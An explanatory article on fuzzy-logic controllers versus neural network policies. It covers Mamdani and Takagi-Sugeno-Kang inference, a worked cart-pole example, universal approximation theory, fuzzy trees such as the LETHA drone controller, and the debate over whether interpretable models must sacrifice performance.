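# Fuzzy-logic controllers compared with neural policies: interpretability and performance

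## How a fuzzy controller turns measurements into actions

A fuzzy-logic controller is a program that controls a machine using if-then rules written in everyday terms, such as "if the pole leans right and is still, push right". In fuzzy logic a statement can be partly true, so a pole can count as somewhat upright and somewhat leaning at once. The controller blends the conclusions of all the rules that partly apply. Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965, and by the late 1970s engineers were using fuzzy rules to run a steam engine and a cement kiln.

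A neural policy also turns measurements into actions, but it uses a neural network, which passes the measurements through layers of multiplication and addition. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and even a small network has thousands of them. An engineer can read a fuzzy rule, object to it and change it, but nobody reads a weight that way. The choice between the two kinds of controller depends on how much performance is lost by using readable rules, and on how readable a controller still is once it performs well enough to use.

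A fuzzy controller and a neural controller are both policies, which are rules or functions that map what a system observes, its state, to the action it takes. In reinforcement learning (RL), a computer finds a policy by trial. Each action produces a new state and a numerical reward, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward. The total reward over an episode is the return. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines the goal of learning as finding the policy with the highest expected return.

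*Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) gives a small example from the engineering company Siemens. A cart runs on a short track with a pole hinged on top, and every 0.025 seconds the policy applies a force between −10 and +10 newtons (N) to keep the pole up. The reward is 0 while the pole is near upright and the cart is near its target, −1 once the pole has fallen or the cart has left its permitted stretch of track, and −0.1 otherwise. The best possible return is therefore zero. The paper multiplies future rewards by 0.97 for each step of delay, so a fall 23 steps ahead counts about half as much as a fall now.

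### From a number to a word

Lee (1990), in *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems*, illustrates fuzzy terms with the speed of a car. "Slow" is below about 40 miles per hour, "moderate" is close to 55, and "fast" is above about 70. A fuzzy controller uses a membership function for each term, a curve that gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a measurement fits the term. An ordinary program would need cut-offs between the terms instead, so a tiny change in speed near a cut-off would change both the car's category and the control action.

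The simplest curve is a triangle with feet at $a$ and $c$ and its peak at $b$:

$$\mu(x)=\max\left(0,\ \min\left(\frac{x-a}{b-a},\ \frac{c-x}{c-b}\right)\right)$$

The left-hand fraction rises from 0 at $a$ to 1 at $b$, the right-hand one falls from 1 at $b$ to 0 at $c$, and the minimum selects the fraction for the side of the peak where the measurement lies. At the ends of the range, designers often use a "shoulder", which stays at 1 instead of falling back to 0. *Interpretable Fuzzy Inference for UAV Target Tracking Using Bounding-Box Geometry* (Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) uses shoulders so that an extreme measurement still belongs to some term.

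Hein and colleagues use Gaussian curves instead, with a centre $c$ and a width $\sigma$:

$$\mu(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{(x-c)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With a Gaussian membership function, the degree is 0.61 one width away from the centre and 0.01 three widths away, and it never reaches zero. This matters to anyone editing a rule, because every rule with Gaussians has at least a slight influence everywhere, whereas a rule with triangles has none beyond their feet.

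A degree expresses how well a word fits a measurement, not a probability. If a pole is "leaning right" to degree 0.4, the sensor may still give its angle exactly. Someone has to draw the curves that assign these degrees. Lee treats this as a subjective choice with some practical constraints; wide curves, for instance, make a controller less sensitive to sensor noise. A reader therefore needs to see the curves as well as the words to know what a rule does.

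### Rules and firing strengths

A rule has the form "if $x_1$ is $A$ and $x_2$ is $B$, then the action is $z$". Many rule bases cover every combination of terms, so the number of rules is the product of the numbers of terms for each input. Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control*, steer a simulated underwater vehicle along a pipeline using two inputs with five triangular terms each, which gives 25 rules. Ahmari and colleagues use three inputs with three terms each, which gives 27. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method* (2026) combines two inputs with two terms each and five accelerating, braking and idling actions into 20 rules. In that rule base, one curve for "long" serves all ten rules that contain the word, so the reader has to learn each word only once.

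The conditions of a rule hold to some degree for the present measurements, and that degree is the rule's firing strength. There are two common ways to compute the "and":

$$w_i=\mu_{A_i}(x_1)\cdot\mu_{B_i}(x_2)\qquad\text{or}\qquad w_i=\min\big(\mu_{A_i}(x_1),\ \mu_{B_i}(x_2)\big)$$

A fuzzy controller can calculate how strongly a two-condition rule fires by taking either the minimum or the product of the conditions' degrees of truth. The product takes both conditions into account instead of only the worst-fitting one, so a rule with two half-true conditions fires at 0.25 rather than 0.5.

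### Mamdani and TSK outputs

The controller must then turn several partly firing rules into one number for the motor. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists the standard names for each step in the full sequence: fuzzification (numbers to degrees), inference (degrees to firing strengths and rule outputs), aggregation (merging the outputs) and defuzzification (back to a number). The two main designs differ in the form of a rule's conclusion.

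In a Mamdani controller, named after the engineer Ebrahim Mamdani, the conclusion is another fuzzy term $D_i$, such as "turn sharply left", with its own membership function over the possible outputs $u$. The controller clips each of these curves at the height of the rule's firing strength, lays the clipped shapes over one another, keeps the upper outline, and takes the centre of gravity of the resulting area:

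$$\mu_{\text{out}}(u)=\max_i\ \min\big(w_i,\ \mu_{D_i}(u)\big),\qquad u^*=\frac{\int u\,\mu_{\text{out}}(u)\,du}{\int \mu_{\text{out}}(u)\,du}$$

In a Takagi-Sugeno-Kang (TSK) controller, often just Takagi-Sugeno, the conclusion $z_i$ is a number or a linear formula in the inputs, and the output is the average of the conclusions, weighted by firing strength:

$$u^*=\frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad z_i=\text{constant}\quad\text{or}\quad z_i=p_i x_1+q_i x_2+t_i$$

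Mamdani controllers are usually considered more readable than TSK controllers, and their individual rules are, because both the condition and the conclusion are in words. An operator can judge whether "if the target is left and near, turn sharply left" is good advice without knowing the mathematics. The output is harder to trace to the rules because it is computed from the area under merged shapes, where overlaps count once, so it is not a simple sum of each rule's contribution. A TSK controller with constant conclusions uses numbers instead of words in the conclusion, but its output splits exactly into one contribution per rule. If the conclusions are linear formulas, the contributions still add up, but the rules are harder to read. *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2026) describes each of these rules as a small linear model valid in its own region.

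Ahmari and colleagues built a Mamdani controller and a Takagi-Sugeno controller on the same 27 sets of conditions. Each estimated how far a drone should turn to face a ground robot, based on the position, size and shape of a box drawn around the robot in the drone's camera image. On held-out images from a set of 6,169, the Mamdani version, with five output words from "sharp left" to "sharp right", was off by 4.04 degrees on average, and the Takagi-Sugeno version by 0.14 degrees. Both got the direction right about equally often by the paper's measure (91 and 90 per cent).

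The difference can't be attributed entirely to the Mamdani model's use of words, because only the other model was fitted to data. The designers chose the Mamdani conclusions by a common-sense scheme, but set the other model's 108 coefficients by a least-squares fit to the training images. A Mamdani controller with fitted output terms would presumably close some of the gap. The drone also stood still throughout, so the errors reflect only estimation, not flight performance.

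### A pole that leans four degrees

For example, a TSK controller for balancing a pole on a cart can take two inputs, the pole's angle and its turning speed. The angle has the terms "leaning left", "upright" and "leaning right", with triangular membership functions that peak at −10, 0 and +10 degrees. The turning speed has the terms "moving left", "still" and "moving right", with peaks at −5, 0 and +5 degrees per second. Each triangle ends where its neighbour peaks. Pairing every angle term with every speed term gives nine rules, and each rule outputs a fixed force on the cart, positive to the right.

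Suppose the pole leans 4 degrees right and is turning left, towards the vertical, at 1 degree per second. It is "upright" to degree (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6 and "leaning right" to degree 4/10 = 0.4. It is "still" to degree (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8 and "moving left" to degree 1/5 = 0.2. The remaining terms get 0, so five of the nine rules do not fire. With "and" computed as a product, the other four fire as follows.

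| Conditions | Firing strength | Force in the rule | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| upright, still | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0 N | 0 N |
| upright, moving left | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | −5 N | −0.6 N |
| leaning right, still | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | +10 N | +3.2 N |
| leaning right, moving left | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0 N | 0 N |

The strengths add up to 1, so the division changes nothing:

$$u^*=\frac{0.48\cdot 0+0.12\cdot(-5)+0.32\cdot 10+0.08\cdot 0}{0.48+0.12+0.32+0.08}=2.6\ \text{N}$$

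The same calculation can be written as a sentence: "The controller pushes right with 2.6 N because the pole leans somewhat to the right and is nearly still (+3.2 N), but is also close to upright and drifting left (−0.6 N)." This sentence includes every part of the calculation except the two rules whose output is zero force.

Those two rules still affect the force, though. If the pole were perfectly still at the same angle, the force would be 0.4 × 10 = 4 N. The leftward drift therefore lowers the force by 1.4 N, but the sentence attributes only 0.6 N to it. The other 0.8 N comes from the last row of the table, which shifts a weight of 0.08 from the +10 N rule to a rule with no force. That rule makes sense because the pole is already on its way back. A list of contributions therefore shows exactly how the controller computed the force, but it does not directly show what the force would have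 been if the pole had not been moving. Finding that means running the sum again, which takes a minute with nine rules.

Corrections are just as local. An engineer who finds the push too strong can lower the +10 N in the third row to +8 N, which reduces the force in this state to 1.96 N. The change has no effect when the pole leans left or turns faster than 5 degrees per second, because the rule has zero strength in those states.

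The force also depends on the arithmetic behind the rules. With the minimum as "and", the four strengths become 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, and the weighted average drops from 2.6 to 2.1 N. If the forces become Mamdani terms, as triangles 10 N wide at the base and centred on −5, 0 and +10 N, the centre of gravity lies at 3.0 N. Three controllers with the same nine rules would thus all push gently to the right, but with forces of 2.1, 2.6 and 3.0 N. Someone who has to guarantee a limit on the force therefore cannot do it from the wording of the rules alone.

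### The same kind of decision in a neural network

Now take a small neural policy with 8 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 2 outputs. Each unit in a hidden layer forms a weighted sum of everything in the layer before it, adds a constant (its bias), and passes the result through a fixed curve $\phi$. The whole policy is

$$a=W_3\,\phi\big(W_2\,\phi(W_1 s+b_1)+b_2\big)+b_3$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, and the $W$ and $b$ are tables of weights and biases. The layers hold 8 × 64 + 64 = 576, then 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160, then 64 × 2 + 2 = 130 of these numbers, which makes 4,866. The pole controller has fifteen: nine forces and six peaks. The comparison flatters the fuzzy side, since the pole controller has only two inputs. A full grid of three terms over eight inputs would need 3⁸ = 6,561 rules, more than the network has weights, which is one reason why designers of larger fuzzy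 controllers connect several small ones in a tree.

Anyone with the network's 4,866 numbers can recompute every action, but no single number has a meaning of its own, because the effect of a weight in the first layer depends on thousands of others in later layers. This also makes the network hard to edit, since it has no table row to change from +10 to +8. Hein and colleagues describe this problem for networks that estimate how good each action is, where adjusting the weights to fit one new experience also shifts the estimates for unrelated states in ways nobody can predict.

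Researchers can still explain such a policy, but they have to add the explanation afterwards. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining policies with several goals, defines the two usual terms. Intrinsic explainability comes from restricting the policy to a form that people can follow, such as a decision tree or a short program. Post-hoc explainability keeps the opaque network as the policy and interprets it with a separate method after training. One popular method trains a second, readable model to imitate the network. *ORCAID* (2026) does this by fitting rules to the behaviour of a given deep network. Of the papers on readable policies that Saulières sorted, 54 learn a readable policy directly and 34 train a readable substitute for an opaque one.

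The pole controller's four rules explain its 2.6 N output directly, because the controller used them to calculate that force. Rules taken from a model that imitates a neural network describe the imitation, and they hold for the network only as far as the two agree. Researchers call this agreement fidelity, and it can be low in the rare states where an explanation is most needed. An engineer can discard the network and run the imitation instead. The rules then explain the policy directly, but it is a different policy, and its return may be lower.

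A policy can be written in a readable form without anyone having understood it. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this. They define a class of models, including fuzzy rules, as interpretable, then search for the best policy within that class without involving any readers. Even a clear rule base shows only which rules fired and how strongly. It doesn't explain why the force is 10 N rather than 8 N, which depends on how the rules were produced.

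### Where the rules come from

The oldest source of a fuzzy controller's rules is a person who already knows how to do the job. In *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (1975, reprinted 1999), Mamdani and Assilian turned a human operator's stated rules of thumb for a model steam engine into an automatic controller, which did far better than they had expected. According to Lee, rules can also come from operating manuals, questionnaires and records of what skilled operators do.

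A computer can also search for the rules. A genetic algorithm repeatedly recombines parts of the best controllers in a population of candidates. A particle swarm moves many candidate settings towards the best found so far. Hein and colleagues applied both methods to the pole on the cart and scored each candidate by its return in a simulation learned from recorded data. Their swarm tuned the centres, widths and forces of a fixed number of rules, which came to 19 numbers for a two-rule controller with four inputs. Their genetic method also chose which inputs each rule used.

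The third route is gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. Jang (1993), in *ANFIS*, represented a fuzzy system as a network (an "adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system"), so that a learning procedure could start from human if-then rules and fit them to input-output examples. Such systems are called neuro-fuzzy, and *On-Policy Optimization of ANFIS Policies Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) trains one with a standard RL algorithm for neural policies.

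Engineers often combine these approaches, which have different requirements. According to *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025), some well-known early fuzzy RL methods needed experts to supply both the terms and the rules, while a particle-swarm method needs a simulation and requires the number of rules to be fixed in advance.

Learning can weaken the link between the words in the rules and the curves that define them. In the swarm-tuned controllers of Hein and colleagues, every rule has its own Gaussian for every input, so "leaning right" can mean different things in different rules. *Reinforcement learning with Takagi-Sugeno-Kang fuzzy systems* (2023) includes a milder case, a controller for a video game about shooting asteroids. The learning algorithm started from a hand-tuned controller and changed only the numbers in the rules'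 conclusions, so the words kept their meanings. The problem is more severe in the same paper's cart-pole controller, where an ordinary neural network first transformed the measurements, so the fuzzy rules' conditions no longer refer to an angle or a speed that anyone could check. The 2025 work on ANFIS policies starts its membership functions from random positions. As future work, it proposes using SHAP and LIME, two post-hoc tools best known for explaining opaque models, to find out which fuzzy rules are responsible for an action.

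## What theory says about the cost of readable rules

A fuzzy controller with enough rules can imitate any continuous policy as closely as its designer likes. Researchers proved several versions of this result between 1992 and 1995. However, the number of rules needed can be in the millions, too many for a person to read, so keeping the rules readable may still reduce performance.

### Any continuous function, given enough rules

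Wang and Mendel (1992), in *Fuzzy basis functions, universal approximation, and orthogonal least-squares learning*, proved the result for a family of fuzzy systems that includes TSK controllers with constant conclusions. Let $f$ be the policy to imitate, and let $K$ be a closed and bounded set of measurements, such as every combination of readings within the sensors' ranges. If $f$ is continuous, then for any tolerance $\varepsilon>0$ there is a fuzzy system $F$ with

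$$|F(x)-f(x)|<\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } K$$

The universal approximation guarantee depends little on the details of the fuzzy arithmetic. Castro (1995), in *Fuzzy logic controllers are universal approximators*, extended it to a wide class of fuzzy logics and membership functions and to any method of defuzzification. Kreinovich, Nguyen and Yam, in *Fuzzy Systems Are Universal Approximators for a Smooth Function And Its Derivatives*, extended it to the slopes of a smooth function, which determine how sharply a controller reacts to a change in its input.

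Kosko (1994), in *Fuzzy-Systems as Universal Approximators*, pictures each rule as a patch covering part of the function's graph. The controller averages the patches where they overlap, so smaller patches follow the graph more closely. In a controller with one input and triangular terms that each end where the neighbour peaks, if each rule's force equals the target policy's force at that rule's peak, the controller joins these points with straight lines. If the target force never changes by more than $L$ newtons per degree and the peaks are $h$ degrees apart, the error is at most $Lh/2$. With $L=1$ and angles from −10 to +10 degrees, three rules guarantee an error of at most 5 N, 11 rules 1 N, and 21 rules 0.5 N. Halving the guaranteed error requires halving the spacing. With ten inputs, the spacing must be halved along all ten, which multiplies the number of rules by about a thousand.

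This calculation needs a value for $L$. The theorems give no number of rules because they assume only that the function is continuous, so it may be arbitrarily steep. In *A survey on universal approximation and its limits in soft computing techniques* (2003), Tikk, Kóczy and Gedeon conclude that working out how accuracy grows with the number of rules requires some knowledge of the function's smoothness. They also find that neural networks have the same kind of guarantee and the same drawback, since they may need any number of hidden units. Universal approximation is therefore no reason to prefer either kind of policy.

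With any fixed limit on the number of rules, fuzzy controllers are no longer guaranteed to approximate every continuous function to any desired accuracy. *Sugeno controllers with a bounded number of rules are nowhere dense* (1999) proves this for TSK controllers. "Nowhere dense" means that arbitrarily close to any continuous function there is another one that no controller of the permitted size can approximate beyond a certain accuracy. The paper attributes the approximating power of fuzzy controllers to the number of rules alone, rather than to their many adjustable parameters. If a designer limits a controller to 50 rules so that operators can read it, there will be some policies it cannot approximate closely.

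A small set of rules may not be able to represent the policy a designer needs. *Necessary Conditions for Some Typical Fuzzy Systems as Universal Approximators* (1997) finds that a few rules can be enough for a function with few peaks and troughs, even if its formula is complicated, while a rapidly oscillating function needs many. *Additive Fuzzy Systems* (Kosko, 2018) likewise places the best rules at the function's peaks and troughs.

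A controller with few rules can also be hard to read. Kosko describes a theorem by Watkins that two rules can represent any bounded function exactly, provided the designer builds the function into the membership curves. For the sine function, one rule outputs −1 with strength $(1-\sin x)/2$ and the other outputs +1 with strength $(1+\sin x)/2$. Their weighted average is $\sin x$. A reader has to know the sine function already to understand the two terms in these rules. The method is also little help to a designer, who would have to know the target policy before writing the rules.

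Even when a good rule base of reasonable size exists, a learning algorithm may not find it. *Data-driven construction of sugeno controllers* (Haslinger, Bodenhofer and Burger, 2001) showed that fitting a Sugeno controller to example data is an ill-posed problem, meaning roughly that the data do not determine a single stable answer, so the fitting method has to add constraints. Kosko warns that tuning a fuzzy system with just four inputs is often intractable. Human knowledge can help. When Wang and Mendel fitted a controller for a simulated ball rolling on a beam, adding some common-sense rules improved its performance.

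Reinforcement learning is even further from the theorems' setting because it provides only a reward, with no known function $f$ to copy. The best policy may switch abruptly from full left to full right, and a continuous controller cannot match it closely everywhere. Small errors in each action can also add up over an episode, so a controller that closely imitates a good policy may still have a much lower return.

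### When a fuzzy controller is a neural network

A radial basis function network is a neural network whose hidden units each respond most strongly to inputs near a centre of their own. Jang and Sun (1993), in *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems*, showed that some fuzzy systems compute exactly the same function as such a network. The reason is a property of Gaussian curves. If a rule multiplies the degrees of its conditions, and all its curves have the same width $\sigma$, its firing strength is

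$$w_i=\prod_j \exp\left(-\frac{(x_j-c_{ij})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-c_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the response of a hidden unit with centre $c_i$. If each rule's conclusion is a constant, these constants are the network's output weights. The two models then compute the same function, provided there are as many rules as hidden units and both models use a weighted sum or both use a weighted average.

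An engineer could therefore print the same controller as a list of rules or as a table of network weights. Kosko (1998), in *Global Stability of Generalized Additive Fuzzy Systems*, even describes Wang and Mendel's model as a radial basis function network restated in fuzzy notation. So the mathematical form alone cannot make a controller readable. (The policy with two hidden layers and 4,866 weights has no such direct translation, because its units do not each cover one neighbourhood of inputs.)

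Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998), in *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems"*, showed how training can make a fuzzy system's rules unreadable. Their example has two inputs with two terms each, which gives four membership functions and four rules, with each term used in two rules. They converted this system into a network and let a learning algorithm move each hidden unit's centre separately. The trained network still corresponds to a fuzzy system, but one with eight membership functions, so a word such as "hot" has two definitions, as in the swarm-tuned controllers of Hein and colleagues.

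Jang replied that the original result concerned only what the two models compute, not what happens during training. Both sides are right about that, and their disagreement shows that the original system was readable because it used one curve for "hot" in every rule that mentioned it. Ordinary network training does not preserve this. Andersen and colleagues propose keeping the centres on a grid and moving all the units on a grid line together. This keeps one meaning per word but gives the learning algorithm fewer parameters to adjust, which may lower performance.

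### Why the rule base explodes

A full grid of $n$ inputs with $k$ terms each has $k^n$ rules, so the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The alternative is to connect small controllers in a chain. The first merges two inputs into one number, the second merges that number with the third input, and so on. A chain for $n$ inputs has $n-1$ controllers with $k^2$ rules each, if the intermediate numbers also have $k$ terms.

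| Inputs, with five terms each | Rules in one full grid | Rules in a chain of two-input controllers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 625 | 75 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 125 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 225 |

At one rule per second, reading the largest grid would take 113 days and reading the chain less than four minutes.

A controller does not have to use the full grid. The two-rule controllers of Hein and colleagues, for example, had four inputs, and placing rules well lets a fixed number of them approximate the target function better. But Kosko notes that when the designer doesn't know that function, even optimal placement only eases the explosion in the number of rules. He adds that people are poor at guessing rules that involve many variables, so beyond three inputs designers depend increasingly on automatic tuning, which also becomes computationally demanding.

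### Fuzzy trees and genetic fuzzy trees

A chain is the simplest kind of fuzzy tree, which is a set of small fuzzy controllers where the outputs of some are inputs to others. *FIS Trees*, a guide from MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, also describes trees that group related inputs. A robot might use one controller for the distance and angle of the nearest obstacle, another for the distance and angle of its target, and a third to combine the two results into a heading. With three terms per input, this takes 27 rules instead of 81. The intermediate results also have an obvious meaning, which they may not have in a chain.

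*Genetic Fuzzy Trees and their Application Towards Autonomous Training and Control* (Ernest, Cohen and Kivelevitch, 2015) introduced the genetic fuzzy tree (GFT), in which a genetic algorithm finds the rules and tunes the membership functions. Its example, LETHA, commands a simulated squadron of combat drones. The drones must destroy ground targets and use lasers and a limited stock of interceptor missiles to defend themselves against incoming missiles. LETHA consists of eight small fuzzy systems. One uses the remaining mission time and the number of known threats to decide whether the squadron's behavior should be brave, normal or cowardly. Another chooses between laser and interceptor for each incoming missile, and a third decides how long to wait before firing the laser.

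The genetic algorithm trains all these parts together. It represents a rule base as a string with one digit per rule. With two inputs of three terms each, for example, the string 012123133 gives the conclusions of all nine rules. LETHA's full string has 448 digits, with separate sections for each fuzzy system's rules and membership functions. The algorithm builds a complete controller from each string, runs it through a simulated mission and scores it, with 100 points for completing the mission, 20 for each critical target and −40 for losing a drone. When it combines two strings, each section mixes only with the matching section of the other string. Ernest and colleagues calculate that a single fuzzy system for the same problem would need a string of 6.58 × 10¹⁴ digits.

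Because the score applies to the whole tree, nobody has to supply the right answers for intermediate decisions, such as how brave to be at a given moment. But the score also doesn't ensure that an intermediate result means what its label suggests. LETHA fixes the consequence of at least one label. A "cowardly" squadron aims to fire twelve shots at a group of six missiles. In a tree without such fixed consequences, training could turn "bravery" into any number that helped the next controller.

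A genetic fuzzy tree, which both papers abbreviate as GFT, is different from a fuzzy decision tree. A decision tree tests the measurements at each branching point, and in the fuzzy version a case can go partly down several branches at once. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes the nodes of a fuzzy decision tree as components of a fuzzy system, whereas every node of a GFT is a complete fuzzy system with its own rules. Ernest and Cohen's air-combat program, ALPHA, has more than 150 inputs, far too many for any grid. The similar term "generalised fuzzy tree" comes from graph theory, where a fuzzy tree is a kind of network whose links have degrees of strength.

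### What a tree cannot compute

A tree needs fewer rules because it leaves out some combinations of inputs. Ernest and colleagues give an example with four inputs of four terms each and five output terms, where splitting one system into two reduces the count from 1,280 rules to 96. They count every possible conclusion separately, so the single system's 1,280 rules cover 256 combinations of conditions. The two versions perform equally well only if some output terms do not depend on some of the inputs. If the inputs interact in ways the designer overlooked, the tree loses accuracy. A perfectly trained tree can never outperform a perfectly trained single system that connects every input to every output.

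The loss can be severe even with three inputs. Let all three range from 0 to 1, and let the target be

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=x_1x_3+x_2(1-x_3)$$

Here the output is the first sensor's reading $x_1$ when $x_3 = 1$, the second sensor's reading $x_2$ when $x_3 = 0$, and a blend of the two when $x_3$ is in between. Suppose a tree first merges $x_1$ and $x_2$ into a single number $u$, continuous in both, and then computes the output from $u$ and $x_3$.

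The possible pairs $(x_1,x_2)$ form a square. We can compare $u$ at each point on the square's edge with $u$ at the point directly opposite, through the centre. Moving halfway round the edge swaps the two points, so the difference between their values changes sign. Since $u$ is continuous, the difference must be zero somewhere on the way, which means at least one pair of opposite points gives the same $u$. These points lie on opposite sides of the square, so one of the inputs, say $x_1$, is 0 at one point and 1 at the other. When $x_3=1$, the correct outputs are 0 and 1, but the tree must give the same output in both cases because $u$ and $x_3$ are the same. It is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them, however many rules it has. A controller that ignored its inputs and always output 0.5 would have a worst-case error no larger than that.

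Merging a different pair of inputs first does not make the tree exact either, because the remaining step still needs two separate numbers from that pair. The tree can be exact if $x_3$ enters two branches, which MathWorks software allows. One branch computes $x_1x_3$, the other computes $x_2(1-x_3)$, and a third controller adds the results. If each input has the terms "low", with degree $1-x$, and "high", with degree $x$, four rules per controller make the result exact. The first branch, for example, outputs 1 if $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both high, and 0 in its other three rules. The tree does not reduce the number of rules for a problem this small, since it takes 12 and a single three-input controller needs eight.

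There is a more general result of this kind. Buck (1982), in *Nomographic functions are nowhere dense*, studied functions that transform each input separately, add the results and transform the sum once more:

$$h\big(\phi_1(x_1)+\dots+\phi_n(x_n)\big)$$

These functions combine all the inputs into one number, which leaves most continuous functions out of reach in the same sense as for controllers with a limited number of rules. Yet a sum of at most $2n+1$ of them can represent every continuous function of $n$ inputs exactly, and trees can therefore do the same if every input may enter enough branches. The theorem guarantees only that the functions $\phi_i$ and $h$ are continuous, so the branches may compute quantities that an engineer could not name.

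Designers have to judge which interactions to keep. In LETHA, the system that times the laser does not consider the state of the individual drone's weapons. Ernest and colleagues thought this information would matter little at that stage and greatly increase the computation needed for training. Ernest and Cohen believe that good design can minimise or even eliminate the losses from leaving interactions out. That seems plausible where experts know which inputs interact, as fighter pilots presumably do, but less plausible for a problem nobody yet understands.

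### Does a tradeoff have to exist?

The argument that readability must reduce performance starts from the fact that the best readable policy cannot beat the best policy in a larger class that includes every readable policy. This applies when comparing a GFT with a single large fuzzy system, or a controller with ten rules with one that may have a hundred. It doesn't directly apply when comparing a fuzzy controller with a neural network of a given size, because neither class necessarily contains the other.

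It also concerns the best policies that exist, whereas engineers can use only the policies they find. Let $J^*$ be the best return of any policy, $J^*_{\text{class}}$ the best return within the class that the engineer searches, and $J_{\text{found}}$ the return of the policy that training produces. Then

$$J^*-J_{\text{found}}=\big(J^*-J^*_{\text{class}}\big)+\big(J^*_{\text{class}}-J_{\text{found}}\big)$$

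The first part of the loss comes from restricting the class and the second from imperfect training. A tighter restriction cannot reduce the first part, but it may reduce the second by more than it increases the first. LETHA is an extreme example, because a genetic algorithm can search strings of 448 digits but could not feasibly search strings of hundreds of trillions of digits.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that the first part is often close to zero as well. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her explanation relies on the Rashomon set, the set of all models that perform almost as well as the best one. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as the models whose objective, a measure of error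 that can include a penalty for complexity, is within a small tolerance of the minimum. The tolerance typically corresponds to a loss of 1 to 3 per cent in accuracy. Many quite different models often fit a limited amount of data almost equally well, so this set can be large, and a large set probably contains a simple model.

Rudin's evidence comes from predictions based on structured data with meaningful features. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped far more, because it exposed data errors that the team could then correct. She also reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts that needs more than 130 factors. These cases show only that a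 tradeoff isn't inevitable. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, though she thinks some forms of interpretability are possible there without losing accuracy.

In a later paper, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) explains when to expect the effect. She is replying to the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that accurate models generally have to be complex. She argues that noise, meaning that cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes, makes complex models generalise poorly to new data. The analyst therefore has to choose a simpler class of models, in which a larger share perform about equally well. If still simpler functions can approximate these models, some of those functions will perform well too. She grants that the effect may be weaker for problems without noise, such as recognising a chair in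 a picture, where complex neural networks dominate.

In the same paper Rudin objects that Breiman judged decision trees by CART, an algorithm from 1984 that builds a tree step by step without optimising the whole tree. Modern methods often find more accurate trees of a similar size. A fuzzy controller's poor performance may likewise result from its training method rather than its rules.

According to Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, computing the whole Rashomon set, meaning all the models that perform nearly as well as the best one, takes a great deal of time and memory even for small decision trees. Their algorithm approximates the set with a fraction of the time and memory and usually recovers almost all of it, so people can choose among good models using knowledge that is difficult to write into a training objective. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable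 Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to large neural networks, where separate training runs can produce equally good models with different internal mechanisms. An explanation added afterwards describes only the model that training happened to produce, so the paper restricts the set during training to make the resulting model interpretable.

None of this work proves that good simple policies exist for control. Rudin's argument relies on limited data and noisy outcomes, but a simulator can produce as much data as the designer has the computing time to generate, often with no noise. Control tasks may have many good policies for a different reason: small differences in behaviour often don't change the reward. The cart-pole reward of Hein and colleagues, for example, does not penalise small deviations or the forces used to correct them. If a task penalises every small deviation, far fewer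 policies will score well, and a rule base that is slightly wrong everywhere would be penalised at every step.

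## When a rule base is readable: measures and studies with people

A controller made of fuzzy rules can be as hard to understand as a neural network. Alonso and Magdalena (2011), in *Special issue on interpretable fuzzy systems*, warn that fuzzy systems may become black boxes unless designers constrain them throughout the design process. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar (2015), in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, describe how the problem arose. Until about 1990, designers mostly wrote rule bases from expert knowledge, using only a few terms, and researchers assumed that people could read them. In the 1990s the field turned to algorithms that learned rules from data. These systems were accurate, but their rules were extremely complicated. Since about 2000, researchers have tried to make systems both accurate and readable.

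### Counting rules and checking words

A rule base can be hard to read because it contains more than a person can take in, or because its words don't mean what they suggest. *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* (Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera, 2011) sorts the field's measures into two matching groups, complexity and meaning. *Designing Interpretable Fuzzy Systems* (Alonso, Castiello, Magdalena and colleagues, 2021) likewise treats reducing complexity and improving meaning as separate tasks for the designer.

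The complexity measures count rules, conditions, inputs and terms. Gacto and colleagues consider the total number of conditions more informative than the number of rules, because it also reflects how long the rules are. A computer can calculate these counts quickly, so a search algorithm can minimise them while maximising performance.

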